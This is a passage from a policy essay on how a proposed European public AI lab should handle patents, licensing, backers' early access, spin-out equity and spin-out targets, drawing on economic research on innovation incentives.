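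The model has so far assumed that researchers who leave the useful line produce nothing, but some of them might open up new lines. If leaving is worth 10 on average, for example because it has a one-in-ten chance of starting work worth 100, the value of stage 3 in the free lab rises from 12.2 to 16.2. That is just above its value of 16 in the firm, so stage 3 should also stay in the free lab. A lab looking for new architectures therefore has reason to hand over later than one developing a particular tool.

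Some evidence suggests that firms follow ideas more narrowly. Aghion and colleagues cite a study of 49 companies backed by venture capital, only one of which changed its core business between its first business plan and three years after going public. *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation*, a 2010 follow-up by Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues, considered genetically engineered mice and predicted that private researchers would concentrate on late-stage projects. A related study by Fiona Murray and others found that follow-up research increased and covered a wider range of topics after the US government negotiated easier access to some of these mice for academic scientists in the late 1990s.

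The model also depends on the free lab keeping its promise not to interfere. Aghion and colleagues think non-profits can keep it because their managers earn nothing extra by directing researchers toward profitable work. EFAI's director would have an incentive to interfere if spin-outs affected the director's pay, the lab's budget or the backers' goodwill.

### Who should own patents and models

The simplest arrangement is for EFAI to own what its staff produce and license it to companies, but researchers who own little of an invention have less reason to develop it. Norwegian professors owned their inventions until 2003, when a reform gave the universities two thirds of the income. Hans Hvide and Benjamin Jones (2018) found that start-ups and patents by university researchers fell by about half after the reform. EFAI could still own the inventions but give inventors a generous share of the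 income.

Patents may matter less in AI than in most fields. Google has an American patent on the transformer, but this has not stopped its rivals from building on it. European law also restricts patents on software and mathematical methods. Inventors usually have to file before they publish, so EFAI would need a quick filing process to prevent patents from becoming an excuse to delay papers.

Restricting access to data or models can do more harm than patents. The company Celera sequenced many human genes before the public Human Genome Project, and for up to two years it controlled who could use the data and on what terms. Heidi Williams estimated in 2013 that this reduced later research and product development on those genes by 20–30%. She and Bhaven Sampat found that patents on human genes had little effect on follow-up research. This suggests that EFAI should be more careful about exclusive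 deals for models and data than about patents.

The lab should therefore offer a licence open to all companies by default. A spin-out may need exclusive rights to raise money, but the lab can limit those rights to one use and a few years, and take them back if the company does nothing with them. The lab should also keep the right to continue its own research on the idea. Otherwise, a handover would stop it from pursuing the new lines of research that a free lab is good at finding.

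### Early access for backers

EU state-aid rules limit the privileges that corporate backers can receive, but even a short head start could be valuable. A backer that sees a result six months before publication can start building a product, hire the researchers or invest in the spin-out. Kyutai's donors invested in its spin-out. Such deals can help a company get started, but at EFAI they would give backers a reason to prefer research they could invest in.

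The lab could give backers 30 days to check a paper for their own confidential information, with no right to delay it further. It should not let them match other investors' offers for a spin-out. Outside investors would expect to win only when a well-informed backer thought the price too high, so many wouldn't bid. Imec's practice of sharing results among all its paying partners is fairer, but it still excludes everyone who hasn't paid.

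### Shares in spin-outs and staff who leave

If EFAI takes shares in its researchers' companies, the stakes will probably have to be small. A 2023 review for the British government recommended that universities take 10% or less of a new software company, because a larger stake can put off founders and investors. Stakes this small are unlikely to pay for much. If EFAI took 10% and later investment rounds halved its stake, a spin-out would have to sell for €3.2 billion to cover one year of the lab's private funding. The lab should put any such income into an endowment instead of relying on it in the budget.

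EFAI can't do much to stop researchers from leaving to found a company, and probably shouldn't try. Germany lets employers bar former staff from competing for up to two years, but the employer must pay at least half of the person's previous income during that time. California bans nearly all such agreements, so a strict contract would put European researchers at a disadvantage against American rivals. EFAI also wants its discoveries to reach the market, so it would make little sense to sue the people best able to take them there.

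The lab could instead offer founders two years of unpaid leave and a right to return. A researcher whose company failed would bring useful experience back to the lab. The offer would also make founding a company less risky, so more people might leave. The lab would need clear rules about when founders stop using its chips, to comply with state-aid law and to keep its remaining staff from doing unpaid work for a start-up.

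### How spin-out targets bring the pressure back

Public funders like spin-outs because they are easy to count and politicians can visit them. UKRI, Britain's public research funder, says its two new AI labs will support entrepreneurship and spin-outs as well as develop open-source technology. Such support can be harmless, but a spin-out target is riskier because the lab can meet it by choosing projects that are easier to spin out or by spinning projects out too soon.

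Suppose EFAI had 20 teams working on projects like the one in the four-stage example. Each would have a 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% chance of getting through the first two stages, so the lab could expect about two good handovers. If its funders wanted ten, the director could get six by handing projects over after stage 1, when 30% would have succeeded. To reach ten, the lab would have to start with ideas already close to the market, which companies would have funded anyway.

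A study of 3,862 academic life scientists by Pierre Azoulay, Waverly Ding and Toby Stuart (2009) suggests that commercial work need not displace science. Scientists who patented published more papers, and the papers were at least as good. But they also seemed to shift toward questions of commercial interest. Nobody required these scientists to patent, so the study is more relevant to allowing spin-outs than to setting targets for them.

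Aghion and colleagues' analysis of incentives supports the same conclusion. A small reward can be worthwhile in a free lab because it persuades researchers who only mildly dislike the practical work to do it, while the others remain free to decline. A reward large enough to persuade everyone costs more than having a firm do the work. EFAI could therefore give inventors a share of the income from a spin-out, but it should not make their access to chips or their contracts depend on founding one.

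A minimum price would help with timing. In the example, a firm would pay up to 2 for the project after stage 1 and up to 16 after stage 2, so any minimum between those figures would delay the handover until after stage 2, which is the right time. In practice nobody knows the figures, but the lab could ask an independent panel to estimate what a project would be worth after another year of free research, and reject offers below that estimate. A panel that was too optimistic would keep projects in the lab too long, so researchers who disagreed with it should be able to leave and license the idea on standard terms.

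The funders could also agree not to count spin-outs when they decide whether to renew the lab's funding, and to cap the share of computing time that goes to projects nearing a handover, perhaps at 15%. The cap would sometimes delay a good product, but without it, projects with investors waiting would usually have the strongest claim on available computing time.
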